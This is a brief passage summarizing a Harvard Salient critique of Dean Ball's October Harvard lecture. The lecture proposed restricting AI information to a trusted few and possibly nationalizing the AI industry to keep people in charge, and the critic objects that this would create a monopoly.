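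Ball's remedy might itself reduce openness. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of his October lecture at Harvard, he suggested keeping people in charge by restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalizing the industry. The critic replied that this would create a monopoly and leave the public at the mercy of the people who controlled the machines.
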